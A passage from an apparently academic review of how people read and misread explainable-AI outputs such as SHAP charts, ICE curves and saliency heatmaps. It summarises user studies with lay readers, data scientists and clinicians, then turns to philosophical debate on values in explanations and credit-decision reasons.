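In 2021, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* by Chromik and colleagues reported that people took attributions for a single prediction as evidence of how the model behaves in general. The nine participants made the same mistake with ICE curves five years later.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people in the UK. The researchers used simple models of disease risk, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so that every explanation would be faithful and any misunderstanding had to come from how people read it. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and another that it left open, and they could answer "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a bar chart of feature importance showed whether glucose was the most important factor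 for the model, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each factor's effect.

Participants understood what an explanation stated more easily than they recognised what it did not tell them. The two kinds of explanation they understood best, feature importance and a map of how predictions change with two features, were also the ones they over-interpreted most. Designers who test only whether people can read an explanation may therefore miss that people over-interpret it.

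The comparison between the four kinds is less reliable than the general finding because each kind came with its own open statement, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. Many people already believe that a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, so participants may have answered from general knowledge rather than from the chart.

The 2026 interviews confirm the main result for a model that nobody can read directly. They also record the assumptions people used to get from the chart to the conclusion, which true-or-false answers can't show.

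### Why more information did not correct the mistakes

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", a software engineering term for abstractions whose users sometimes need to know the details they hide. An ICE chart doesn't show how the software made it, and whether that makes it leaky depends on the reader's question. A reader can see from the curve what a better payment record would do, but to work out which feature mattered most, they need to know that the method never compared Alex with an average applicant.

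People's mistakes do not seem to come only from missing information. Xuan and colleagues next put all three explanations on one screen, which together held the answers to all four questions. Participants still tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

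A chatbot did no better. It used a language model to identify what a person was asking and then ran a suitable explanation method, so someone who asked about importance got an importance chart. But it never told anyone why the original explanation could not answer the question. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another found it "very confusing" that the ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex.

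Research on teaching has similarly found that people often keep a misconception after reading the correct information, and that they revise it more readily when a text identifies the error, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues used this principle to build the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks each question against a written description of what the current explanation can support. If a question is out of scope, the chatbot explains why and then supplies an explanation that can answer it.

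### Testing the repair

The online study had 316 participants, about half of whom saw SHAP charts and half ICE curves. Some received only the explanation with a brief note. Others could also question a chatbot that explained the limits of the chart, and a further group used the full Navigator. Those with a chatbot asked at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This is how often participants chose it:

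| Help received | SHAP | ICE curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Every step down the table is a statistically significant improvement, and the full Navigator added 37 percentage points for SHAP and 44 for ICE. Without help, people reading SHAP charts recognised the limits no more often than if they had clicked at random, which would have meant choosing "cannot tell" about 28% of the time. They weren't clicking at random, though, because they got 67.6% of the in-scope questions right. The online results also address a doubt about the interviews, where participants might have invented answers because an interviewer expected one. Every online question included an easy way to decline, and most people didn't use it.

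At least some participants with a chatbot had learned to tell in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones. Choosing "cannot tell" more often could by itself have raised their scores, and the instructions encouraged this, since only people with a chatbot were told to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide". But overusing that answer would have lowered their accuracy on the in-scope questions, and with SHAP that accuracy rose to 80.4%.

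The paper's overall scores for SHAP do not match its separate figures for in-scope and out-of-scope questions. With four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions, the scores should average 44.3% without help and 71.6% with the Navigator, but the paper gives 49.3% and 76.0%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

The study has other limitations. No group received a better explanation without also hearing about the limits of the original one, so the claim that the ordinary chatbot fails rests on nine interviews. People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. The test followed immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. It covered two kinds of explanation and one credit model, with mostly non-technical participants. Even after using the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

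A defender of attributions could object that "cannot tell" is the right answer only for someone who relies on the explanation alone. Most people know that lenders rarely penalize a better payment record. Combined with a negative attribution for late payments, that knowledge gives them a good reason to pay on time, even though the chart alone doesn't support it. The scoring was fair because the questions asked people to answer from the explanation, but it probably overstates how often they would act wrongly in real life. Background knowledge helps less with a feature like the number of loans, where the best value is somewhere in the middle.

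The Navigator results also partly support the defender. If a short conversation can more than double the rate at which people recognise an explanation's limits, many of the mistakes come from not knowing how the method works. People can learn that, as they learn to read an X-ray.

### Misreading what the explanation states

People can also misread information shown to them directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background, with stronger colour for greater importance, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so a word's length and meaning were unrelated to its importance.

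These properties affected the ratings anyway. Participants rated short words lower and words with strong positive or negative feeling higher. Ratings also depended on capital letters, the word's grammatical role and how far the participant had got through the experiment. Schuff and colleagues suspected that longer words seem more important because their coloured area is larger. When they replaced the colours with bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared. The effect of emotional words may instead arise because people expect a model that classifies reviews to rely on "terrible" more than on "the", as they would themselves.

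The result doesn't depend on the unusual choice of random colours. Schuff and colleagues also found an effect of word length with scores from Integrated Gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of length, capital letters, grammatical role and order with SHAP values on passages from Wikipedia. So even what people are supposed to read directly from an explanation depends partly on how someone has drawn it.

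### Does a correct explanation help people predict the model?

Knowing what the numbers in a SHAP chart mean is different from understanding the model, which involves knowing, for example, what rule it follows or what it will output for the next applicant. Researchers often measure understanding of the model by asking people to predict its output, a task called forward simulation.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used the task to test whether more faithful explanations produce more understanding. They drew wavy lines with 200 points each. In every line, a 30-point stretch contained either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers simulated the classifier instead of training one, so they knew exactly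 which points determined each answer and could shift the heatmap sideways until it covered only part of the 30-point stretch.

Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean accuracy (chance is 50%) | Described the right pattern |
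| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct heatmaps helped, but the benefit wasn't proportional to their correctness. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. If real methods behave like this, a researcher could improve a poor heatmap considerably without helping anyone who uses it. The percentages don't carry over to SHAP or LIME, though, because real attributions have other errors besides shifting sideways. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or were merely useless to them.

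Participants' scores were more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while others stayed near chance. A correct heatmap showed participants which part of the line the classifier had used, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

Of the 23 participants who predicted well, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, or they may have used a rule of thumb that worked for these lines but would fail on others. Baer and colleagues' data fit either explanation. An auditor who needs to write down what a model does would need more than good predictions.

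### Getting the right answer from the chart

People can also predict a model's output by reading the explanation, without learning much about the model. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's outputs, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality from five measurements. Given signed attributions, all of them roughly added up the bars on each side and chose the side with the larger total.

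Unsigned importance scores led to more varied reasoning. Some students looked at the most important measurements and tried to remember a similar wine. Others guessed from earlier examples which type each measurement favored, and added up the scores. A few ignored the measurements and looked for patterns in the scores. One chose type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. This is unreliable because a measurement's importance depends on its value. Other students became confused and stopped using the explanation.

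Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online with three data sets. Some never saw an explanation. Others trained with one and were tested both with it on the screen and without it. These are the results for people who trained with signed attributions, beside those for people who had no explanation:

| Data set | No explanation at any point | Attributions on screen | Attributions removed |
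| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 68.4% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 94.7% | 56.6% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

The difference between understanding an explanation and understanding a model is clearest in the forest data. People were nearly always right about the model's prediction when they could see the attributions, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen any. These attributions were SHAP values, which add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. People can therefore usually work out the prediction by adding up the bars, without knowing how the model treats elevation or distance to water.

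Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe a general trend of lasting benefit from training with explanations. But in their significance tests, people who had trained with explanations did significantly better once the explanations were removed in only one of six comparisons, the one for unsigned importance scores on the wine data. Average results on the income and wine data were also better after training with explanations, so a smaller benefit is possible.

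A high score in forward simulation therefore does not always show that people learned about the model. In the experiment with wavy lines, the heatmap did not reveal the class, so people could succeed only by learning something about the pattern. In the forest task, the bars practically contained the answer. To find out whether an explanation teaches people about a model, designers should remove it before testing them.

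CoAX is a set of computer models of how people remember examples and compare them with new cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted these models to each participant's answers to infer the strategy behind them. When importance scores were on the screen, 22% to 35% of participants, depending on the data set, seemed to ignore them. The researchers inferred this from 18 answers per session rather than observing it directly. For participants shown signed attributions, an ordinary neural network fitted the answers better than CoAX on one of the paper's two measures. The researchers also excluded 165 other people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the results describe only people who could already read it.

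### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists use the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for the belief that one understands something much more deeply than one does. For example, someone may be sure she knows how a zip works until she is asked to explain it. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to XAI in 2021, arguing that simplified explanations of single predictions can make people overestimate how well they understand a model.

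Later studies support the worry and make it more precise. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants who correctly understood what an explanation stated were more confident than those who didn't, so their confidence was a reasonable guide to their understanding. On questions the explanation left open, confidence was misleading, because participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't answer.

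Baer and colleagues asked their participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. At 70% and 55% overlap, where average accuracy was close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. People's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most correlations were close to zero when they were not. The feeling of understanding therefore sometimes reflected real understanding, but it was least informative for people with faulty explanations, who had no way of knowing that the explanations were faulty. These results were exploratory and came from a short questionnaire with small groups.

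A company that surveys its customers about explanations may choose the one that leaves them worse informed. In the Explanation Navigator study, people who had learned about the limits of the SHAP chart from the chatbot were much better at recognising what they could not conclude from it than people who had received only the chart and a brief note, but they rated the same kind of chart as less detailed. Ratings recovered when the chatbot also supplied an explanation that answered the question.

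## How expertise, role and setting change the reading

Most people in these studies had no training in machine learning. Data scientists build and check models for a living, so they might be expected to read an explanation with little interpretation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000, along with one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP on a complex model, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves on the screen are the model itself.

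The researchers had asked other data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, and they built six of these problems into the task. The most instructive problem involves missing values. People often fill gaps in a column with its average, so the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners (people earning over $50,000) with 38, the average age. In a data set of 1,000 people with 250 high earners, this would move 25 high earners to age 38. If 25 people were already 38 and eight of them were high earners, the share of high earners at that age would jump from 32% to about 66%. A model trained on this data will learn that being 38 predicts a high income, and a faithful explanation will show a spike at that age.

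| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
| --- | --- |
| The data dates from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Filled-in ages cause a spike at 38 | 4 |
| Two features both record education | 3 |
| Someone sorted working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One job category appears under several names | 1 |

Participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

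One participant saw the spike and wasn't sure why it was there, but accepted it because the chart showed it clearly. Another checked the ages with a separate statistical test and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Comparing methods is sensible, but both calculations used the altered ages, so their agreement could not reveal the problem.

A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience measured how well they read the charts, how confident they were and whether they thought the model was ready to use. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least influential features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and their ratings of the model's readiness did not differ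 detectably. Across all versions, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis stood for in a chart of a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it completely.

People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, and some of the relationships were weak. The correlation between experience and confidence that the explanations were reasonable was only −0.17. One participant with four years' experience saw no problems in a scrambled chart, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age.

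Part of the trouble may come from the word "importance". In 2022, Collaris, Weerts and colleagues surveyed 34 data scientists and found that their expectations of feature importance did not always match the assumptions behind the methods. *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, also traces the problem to this term. A data scientist who takes importance to mean "how much the prediction would change if this feature changed" will read a SHAP value as a slope. Training can encourage this misreading, because students first learn linear models, where the number beside each feature is a slope.

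### Ready-made charts and careful work

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether such tools help practitioners at all. They gave 119 people who worked with machine learning a version of the same census task, including the false spike at 38, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had no ready-made explanations, two received fixed charts, and two received interactive dashboards with many ways to explore the model.

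| Tools provided | Correct answers | Minutes | Mental effort (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ready-made explanation | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive dashboard, GAM | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive dashboard, SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The result is worse for the tools than it first appears, because random guessing would score 40%. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct.

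Kaur and colleagues explain the result by *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The short times fit this explanation well, but the answers are weaker evidence than they suggest. People with tools chose a "plausible" option in 280 of 470 answers, or 60%, but three of the five options on each question were plausible, so random clicking would also produce 60%. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence, because people who chose a plausible but wrong answer mostly chose the one that looked most obvious on the chart.

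The experiment compares finished charts with results that people have to produce themselves, so it doesn't show that explanations themselves do harm. People in the first group could produce their own explanations, and the researchers gave them links, some code and optional hints, one of which contained the same kind of chart that other groups saw. The first group read more documentation and wrote more code, which can require a closer look at the data. For example, someone who writes code to plot income against age has to look at the age column.

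Experience did not reliably stop people from settling for a good-enough answer. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong option, but experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and more likely to suspect errors in the data. The 2020 survey found a clearer benefit from experience, perhaps because it tested whether people could read a value from a chart, whereas the later questions required them to reason about the model. The two studies share a lead researcher, a data set and a planted error, so they are not fully independent evidence about data scientists in general.

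### What the same numbers meant to two groups

Training can also lead people to find more in an output than it contains. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 university students on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots that made identical moves and differed only in their explanations.

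The first robot gave reasons for its actions, such as waiting for a gap between the boulders. The second only announced its actions, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five Q-values, the software's learned estimates of how good each available action was. The software always picked the action with the highest value, but the researchers told nobody what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. The students had recently taken exams on the learning method that produces such values.

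Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the others on every quality. They found the robot that made plain announcements easier to understand than the one that gave numbers, but considered the one that gave numbers more intelligent. People without an AI background showed no preference on intelligence. They had less confidence in the robot that gave numbers than in the one that made announcements, whereas the students' confidence in the two did not differ detectably.

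The written comments suggest why. *Explainable AI* (Lahaye, 2024), a university lecture that covers the study, quotes a student who did not understand the robot's method but could see that it used "mathematical calculations". Another student thought people could do "more with numbers" if the robot failed. The students took the numbers as a sign of a procedure that someone could inspect. A participant without an AI background reasoned differently: "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

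The students' view has some merit. If a robot rolls into the lava, a developer who has labelled Q-values can check which action the software overrated. Nobody can do this without labels. The students had no more information about the robot's decisions than the online workers did, but they had learned on the course what such numbers are often good for, and apparently assumed these numbers were useful in the same way.

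Ehsan and colleagues measured how people perceived the robots, not whether people could predict a robot's next move or decide when to rely on it. Students on one course may also differ from online workers in ways unrelated to AI. The study does show that people can favour the same output for opposite reasons, so a survey that recorded only their rankings would miss a large difference in interpretation.

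### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians usually know medicine well but know little about the explanation method. Their medical knowledge might be enough for them to notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. If a heatmap highlights a bone in a chest X-ray as the reason for diagnosing pneumonia, a doctor might question that reason, knowing that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study, which they published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, and participants judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some cases they saw the predictions of an ordinary AI model. For others the predictions were systematically biased, for example towards pneumonia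 in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed by these amounts in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat, but they fell far short of reversing the loss.

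This study measured clinicians' decisions, which matter most to patients, but we can't tell from a diagnosis how a clinician interpreted the heatmap. Some may not have noticed that it highlighted an irrelevant area. Others may have noticed but dismissed it as a software quirk, understandably, given how some heatmap methods behave on untrained networks. Written cases also leave out much of hospital practice. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a radiologist, or learn over several weeks that the software is unreliable for older patients.

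### Subject, method and data

Interpreting the false spike at 38 and the misplaced highlight on an X-ray requires three kinds of knowledge, and few readers have all of them. For the X-ray, suppose the heatmap highlights the shoulder, where the hospital that supplied most of the pneumonia cases always places a metal marker.

| Knowledge of | Spike at age 38 | Highlight on the shoulder |
| --- | --- | --- |
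| The subject | Pay does not normally jump for a single year of age | The shoulder shows no sign of pneumonia |
| The method | A GAM's curve is part of the model, so the model really does treat 38 differently | Some heatmaps mostly trace edges, so the highlight needs checking on a network with random weights |
| How people collected the data | Someone filled gaps with the average age, which is 38 | The marker identifies the hospital |

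Knowledge of the subject makes a reader suspicious but doesn't reveal the cause of the problem. The participant with two months' experience was right to worry about the spike in age, but attributed it to a boom that had benefited one group of people, and objected that the model didn't account for their getting older. This theory about income was reasonable but false. The spike came from the way gaps in the data had been filled, so anyone who acted on the theory might collect more recent census data, fill the gaps in the same way and produce another spike.

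Familiarity with a subject can also make readers less suspicious than they should be. One participant in the survey, who was shown a SHAP chart with scrambled feature names, built a story about a married, college-educated person in full-time work and concluded that the high predicted income "makes actual sense". People know so much about income that they can find a reason for almost any feature to matter.

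A reader who understands the method knows where an oddity could have come from. A SHAP chart of age, unlike a GAM's curve, also reflects the analyst's choice of target quantity, so the reader has to consider that choice before attributing an oddity to the model. But even a reader who understands Shapley values can't tell from the chart that a clerk or a program filled in missing ages. To find that out, she has to ask whoever prepared the data or count how many people in it are exactly 38.

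Training therefore changes what a reader has to interpret. A novice may wonder whether a long bar is good or bad, while an expert knows that but has to decide whether a spike reflects the labour market, the model, the explanation method or a column of filled-in ages. The expert's questions are harder, but she can often check the answers. If deleting the filled-in ages and retraining the model removes the spike, she has good evidence that they caused it.

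### Colleagues, customers and culture

People also influence one another's decisions about which explanations to accept. Several data scientists in the 2020 study trusted SHAP or the GAM software because it was public and popular, although they didn't fully understand its output. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This trust has some basis, because if thousands of people use a program, somebody will probably have noticed if it calculates Shapley values incorrectly. But its popularity is no evidence that those values answer a particular data scientist's question, or that the ages in her data are real.

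A person's job influences what they look for in a model's output. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who found that business analysts and data scientists read the same accuracy score differently. The analysts took it to show whether the system was good or bad, while the data scientists wanted to know which kinds of error it made. Suppose ten of a bank's 100 loan applicants would fail to repay. A model that approves everybody is 90% accurate but never identifies a bad loan. An analyst might call the model good and a data scientist might call it useless, even though both have read the score correctly.

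The audience matters too. The 2020 survey asked participants how they would convince a customer that the model should or should not be deployed. Some would have asked the customer to trust their judgement. Others would have used the charts and the stories they had built around them, even though the charts were meant to help them find faults. This group included people who had evaluated the explanations only superficially.

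None of these experiments varied who was accountable for mistakes. The data scientists rated an imaginary deployment, and the clinicians diagnosed patients on paper. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying people for good performance might improve their results. Someone who is responsible for approving a model might likewise study the age column more closely, or might look only for a chart that will satisfy the person reviewing her work. Both seem plausible, and these studies don't show which is more common.

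There is even less evidence about culture. Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, argues that people in different societies may expect different things of transparency, privacy and accountability, and that little XAI research covers the Global South. One of her examples is that people often share devices in places where collective interests take priority over individual privacy. A lender that scores applicants from their phone records might tell a woman that late-night use lowered her score. She may take this as a comment on her habits if only she uses the phone, but if she shares it with three relatives, she may conclude, quite possibly correctly, that the lender has scored the wrong person.

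Okolo's paper proposes an approach and reports no user data. The research she cites on cultural differences is mostly about privacy, interface design and fairness rather than how people read explanations. Participants in the robot and clinician studies all lived in the United States. People elsewhere may read explanations differently, but there isn't enough evidence to say how readings differ between countries such as India and the Netherlands, or whether they differ more than the readings of two people in the same office.

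### Can better displays and training bring readers together?

Some of the disagreement comes from poor design. In the 2020 survey, people who used the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the feature names were scrambled. The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so the display may not explain all of the difference.

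Collaris, Liang and Willemsen isolated the effect of the display more carefully in two experiments with 546 participants in total. They compared three ways of drawing feature importance: simple bars, waterfall plots (in which each bar starts where the previous one ended) and force plots (which put all the contributions on a single line). Simple bars worked as well as waterfall plots, even when the test targeted what waterfall plots are designed to show. Force plots seemed to do worse. These results did not depend on participants' skills or experience, which is evidence against the idea that every group of readers needs its own kind of chart.

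Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tested understanding. They also reported benefits from interactivity, whereas the dashboards in the 2024 experiment required more effort than fixed charts without improving accuracy. These findings may be compatible, because "interactive" covers very different designs. The dashboards gave practitioners dozens of controls and left them to work out what to ask, and one participant complained about the number of colours, words and toggles. The Explanation Navigator, which helped lay readers recognise a chart's limits, started from the reader's own question instead.

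Training may also help people recognise limits. Eight of the eleven data scientists saw that they could not learn how to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases, and only on this question did their average confidence fall below 5 out of 7. They had presumably learned at work that a few errors seldom reveal a pattern, but they had not learned to be similarly wary of the chart of age, which looked complete.

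Clear displays and statements of scope can therefore help people agree on what a chart shows and which conclusions it leaves open. Two data scientists who agree on both can still disagree about why the model favours people aged 38, because the answer depends on how someone handled missing ages in the data. A developer could add that information to the display, but only if someone thought to ask for it.

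## Where values enter an explanation

A data scientist who traces the spike at age 38 to filled-in data still has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to report. Retraining the model costs money, while leaving it in use means some people will get wrong decisions. The chart doesn't show how to weigh one against the other. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this kind of weighing belongs in science, and if it does, an explanation may not be value-neutral even when every number in it is correct.

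### The value-free ideal and the case against it

According to the *value-free ideal*, contextual values should play no part in scientific inference, the step from evidence to conclusion. Epistemic values such as accuracy and simplicity may guide that step, and contextual values may guide the choice of what to study. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward points out that people rightly spend more on diseases that affect humans than on diseases that affect koalas. Defenders of the ideal accept this and object only when a scientist's hopes or politics affect what she concludes from her results.

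Critics start from the fact that evidence alone never forces a general conclusion. Richard Rudner argued in 1953, and Heather Douglas again in 2000, that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis always risks being wrong, so she has to judge how much evidence is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this risk of error *inductive risk*. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, repeats Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that distinguishes people from other shapes. Fairly low accuracy is acceptable if the program only switches on an office light, but not if it helps a self-driving car avoid collisions.

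Whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on the scientist's background assumptions. Helen Longino argued in 1990 that scientists have to use contextual values to choose between these assumptions when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. For example, a heatmap that highlights a chicken's beak is evidence that the classifier learned something about beaks only if the method does more than trace edges. Researchers can test that assumption on a network with random weights, so they don't need values to settle it. Longino's argument is stronger for assumptions that are hard to test, such as the assumption that a language model computes with concepts people have words for.

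Longino later argued that even the epistemic values are not neutral. Scientists usually count agreement with accepted theories in a theory's favour. But if the accepted theories ignore women, this preference helps to keep women ignored, so choosing it over a preference for novel theories is partly political. Johnson's example concerns simplicity, which is also considered an epistemic value. Regulators approved a sleeping drug although its trials had not accounted for differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, but women then took doses that were too high.

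### Four senses of "value-laden"

People who argue about whether a choice is "value-laden" may mean different things by the term. Ward distinguishes four senses, and the bank's choice of a counterfactual can illustrate all of them. The bank told the applicant to cut her debts to 8,000 rather than raise her income to 36,000.

| Sense | The choice is value-laden if | For example |
| --- | --- | --- |
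| Rational | contextual values justify it | It is fairer to suggest a change she can afford |
| Motivational | contextual values are the chooser's own reason | The analyst wants her to get a loan soon |
| Causal | somebody's contextual values influenced it | The analyst follows a template that a consumer-minded manager wrote |
| Objectual | it helps or harms something people value | She spends her savings on paying off debts |

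Almost every choice about an explanation is value-laden in the causal and objectual senses. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Ward, considers such claims trivial for machine learning, because someone's practical aims led to the project and its results affect people. The rational and motivational senses matter more for value-neutrality, which concerns the judgements behind an output rather than its effects. An explanation can harm someone even if nobody made a contextual value judgement in producing it.

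Some philosophers reply to the critics that a scientist can always choose at random between the options that the evidence leaves open. Explanation software does something similar if it finds two equally close counterfactuals and returns one at random. Ward tests this reply against each sense. A random choice removes the motive, since nobody at the bank preferred to mention debts, but it still affects the applicant's savings. Values may still have had a causal influence if, for instance, the bank let the software choose to save staff time. The bank also no longer needs values to justify the choice, but only because it has stopped trying to justify it. If the applicant asks why she heard about debts and not about income, the bank can tell her that the software picked at random, but it can't give her a reason for the choice.

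### Choosing the question and the comparison

US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these reasons with counterfactuals. Principal reasons justify a decision by identifying what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals serve as advice.

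Suppose a past bankruptcy lowered an applicant's score more than anything else, but she would get the loan with a small raise. If the bank mentions only the raise, she never learns that the bankruptcy counted against her, and she can't object if the record is wrong. If it mentions only the bankruptcy, she may not realise that a small raise would get her the loan. Both explanations are accurate, but Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between them, and add that people rarely recognise they are making a choice.

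Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, asks what a list of important features leaves out. She imagines Nora, whose job application an algorithm rejects. If the algorithm uses gender, "because she is a woman" may be a true explanation that Nora understands, but Kasirzadeh argues that it is not a good one, since the algorithm should not have used gender. Her argument seems to confuse a good explanation with a good reason for the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination would want this explanation. Kasirzadeh is still right that a list of features leaves things out, because someone who asks only which of Nora's features mattered takes for granted the training data, the choice of features to record and the decision to use an algorithm.

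People also have to decide whom to treat as normal. An official interpretation of the US credit rules, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to find a principal reason. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented case, the pass mark is 60:

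| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Debts | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Years in job | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 68 |

Her largest shortfall is 10 points on debts when she is compared with people who just passed, and 13 points on income when she is compared with all applicants. The lender could give either debts or income as the main reason for its decision. As with the income attribution that changed sign between two reference groups, the model doesn't determine which comparison is right. People who just passed are the better comparison if she wants to know how close she came, while all applicants are better if she wants to know where she stands among them. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

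### Values in the methods themselves

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, argue that explanation methods embody values, in addition to those of the people who use them. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. Its supporters reject a "view from nowhere" and ask whose experience a supposedly universal standard reflects. They need not be relativists, since they can still say that one account is less false than another.

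They mainly dispute the claim that certain axioms are desirable for every explanation, such as the requirement that attributions add up to the total effect. This requirement suits a linear model, in which each feature contributes separately, but in many models the features interact. Suppose model A gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a steady income and a clean record, and 0 to everyone else. Model B gives 0.5 for each. Compared with someone who has neither, an applicant with both gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for each feature under either model. But losing her clean record would lower her score by 1 under model A and by only 0.5 under model B.

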